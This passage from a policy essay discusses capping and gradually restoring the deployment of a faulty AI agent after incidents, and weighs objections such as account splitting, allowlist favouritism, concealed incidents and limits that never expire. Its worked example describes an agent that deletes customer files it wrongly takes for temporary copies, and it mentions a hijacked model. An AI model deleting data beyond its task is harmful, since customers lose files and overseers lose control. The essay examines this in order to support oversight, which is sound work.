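On day 11, an engineer reproduces the fault. When a customer's file storage stops responding, the agent deletes files it takes to be temporary copies. This fault explains 15 of the 28 acts. The team simulates different storage failures, and the faulty agent deletes files in 90 out of 100 simulations. The repaired agent deletes none in 300, so by the rule of three, it probably fails in fewer than 1 per cent of such cases.

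At this point the company could bar the agent from deleting files and lift the cap immediately, which would be better if customers could manage without deletion. But suppose a third of tasks require deleting files. The company then waits for the repair and restores use in stages.

| Days | Tasks a day | Condition for the next step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–14 | 500,000 | Engineers find the cause and test a repair | Repair released on day 15 |
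| 15–24 | 500,000 | No deletion of this kind in 3 million tasks for ordinary customers | None |
| 25–30 | 1 million | No deletion of this kind, and fewer than 12 serious acts in total | No such deletion; 7 serious acts |
| From 31 | 2 million | Final review after two weeks | Fewer than 42 serious acts needed to close the case |

From day 15 to day 24, the company counts only ordinary customers' tasks because approved customers account for 40 per cent of use under the cap but only 10 per cent normally. If the repair had no effect, the chance of seeing no such deletions in 3 million tasks would be about 4 per cent. If even one occurred, the engineers would resume work and the cap would stay in place.

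The limit of 12 serious acts in the next stage is less reliable. It would catch a doubled rate only about half the time, so the company needs the final review. Over two weeks at full volume, the company expects 28 serious acts if the rate is normal and 56 if it has doubled. A limit of 42 would raise a false alarm about 1 per cent of the time and miss a doubled rate about 2 per cent of the time.

Before the repair, the cap turned away 19.5 million tasks and prevented about 39 serious acts. If half those tasks went to a competitor whose agent causes one serious act per million, the net reduction was about 29. The other 9.75 million tasks went undone. The cap was therefore worthwhile only if a serious act does more damage than leaving roughly 330,000 tasks undone, or if customers could easily postpone most of the tasks. This is plausible if the serious acts were deleted backups, but not if they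 were invoices filed in the wrong folder, in which case the company should have left the service alone while it looked for the cause.

### Practical objections

Users can get around a cap by opening more accounts. A cap on total use keeps them from raising the total, but they can still take other people's share. If a company divides capacity equally among accounts and one customer in twenty opens five, those customers get about a fifth of it. Basing each customer's allowance on their use before the incident removes most of the advantage, because a new account has no history. The company would still have to leave a small allowance for real newcomers, which might be enough for an attacker.

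Critical services could lose access to a model, or keep access to a faulty one, which may be worse. In O'Brien and colleagues' case of the hijacked Model D, approved customers kept receiving nonsense in about 15 per cent of answers. Approved customers therefore need a fallback as well as an exemption, and staff who check the model's work until the company repairs it. O'Brien and colleagues add that in some areas, such as decisions to launch nuclear weapons, relying on a fallback may be riskier than limiting the model's role in the first place. They also want contracts to allow exceptions to promises of uninterrupted service, so that a company doesn't restore a dangerous model to avoid paying compensation.

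Whoever writes an allowlist can favour friends. An AI company might protect its largest customers and cut off a startup that competes with it, and a government might reward political allies. One safeguard is to approve customers before any incident, using a published test such as whether people would be hurt if the service stopped. An outside auditor could check the list, and the company could publish how many customers of each type are on it. This would make favouritism easier to detect, but officials who can override the list in an emergency could still abuse that power.

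A more serious objection is that companies will hide incidents to avoid deployment cuts. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers usually see the danger first and have the least incentive to report it. Outside researchers who find a problem have little power to force a response. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes his experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers. He says the developers listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it, and don't guarantee that they will act.

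Penalties for concealment help only if companies think they are likely enough to be caught. Suppose a cut in deployment would cost a company €10 million, while hiding the incident would lead, if discovered, to the same cut and a €50 million fine. Hiding it has the lower expected cost if the chance of discovery is below one in six. Regulators can raise that chance by having auditors search a random sample of logs and by protecting employees who report problems. They can also reduce what companies lose by reporting if they start with small, short cuts. Zhang and colleagues note that under the EU's Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which already helps a little. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could also pool the losses from withdrawing a model, as shipowners do with some of their risks.

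Temporary limits tend to stay in place. American drug restrictions and California's new limits on robotaxi fleets have no expiry date. An expiry date forces the regulator to justify a renewal, but it also gives a company a reason to delay until the limit expires. A regulator could prevent this by pausing the countdown while the company owes it data. For a confirmed catastrophic danger, automatic expiry would be reckless, because the limit could lapse merely because an official missed a deadline. Regular reviews with published reasons are safer in that case, although they make the limit more likely to outlast the danger.
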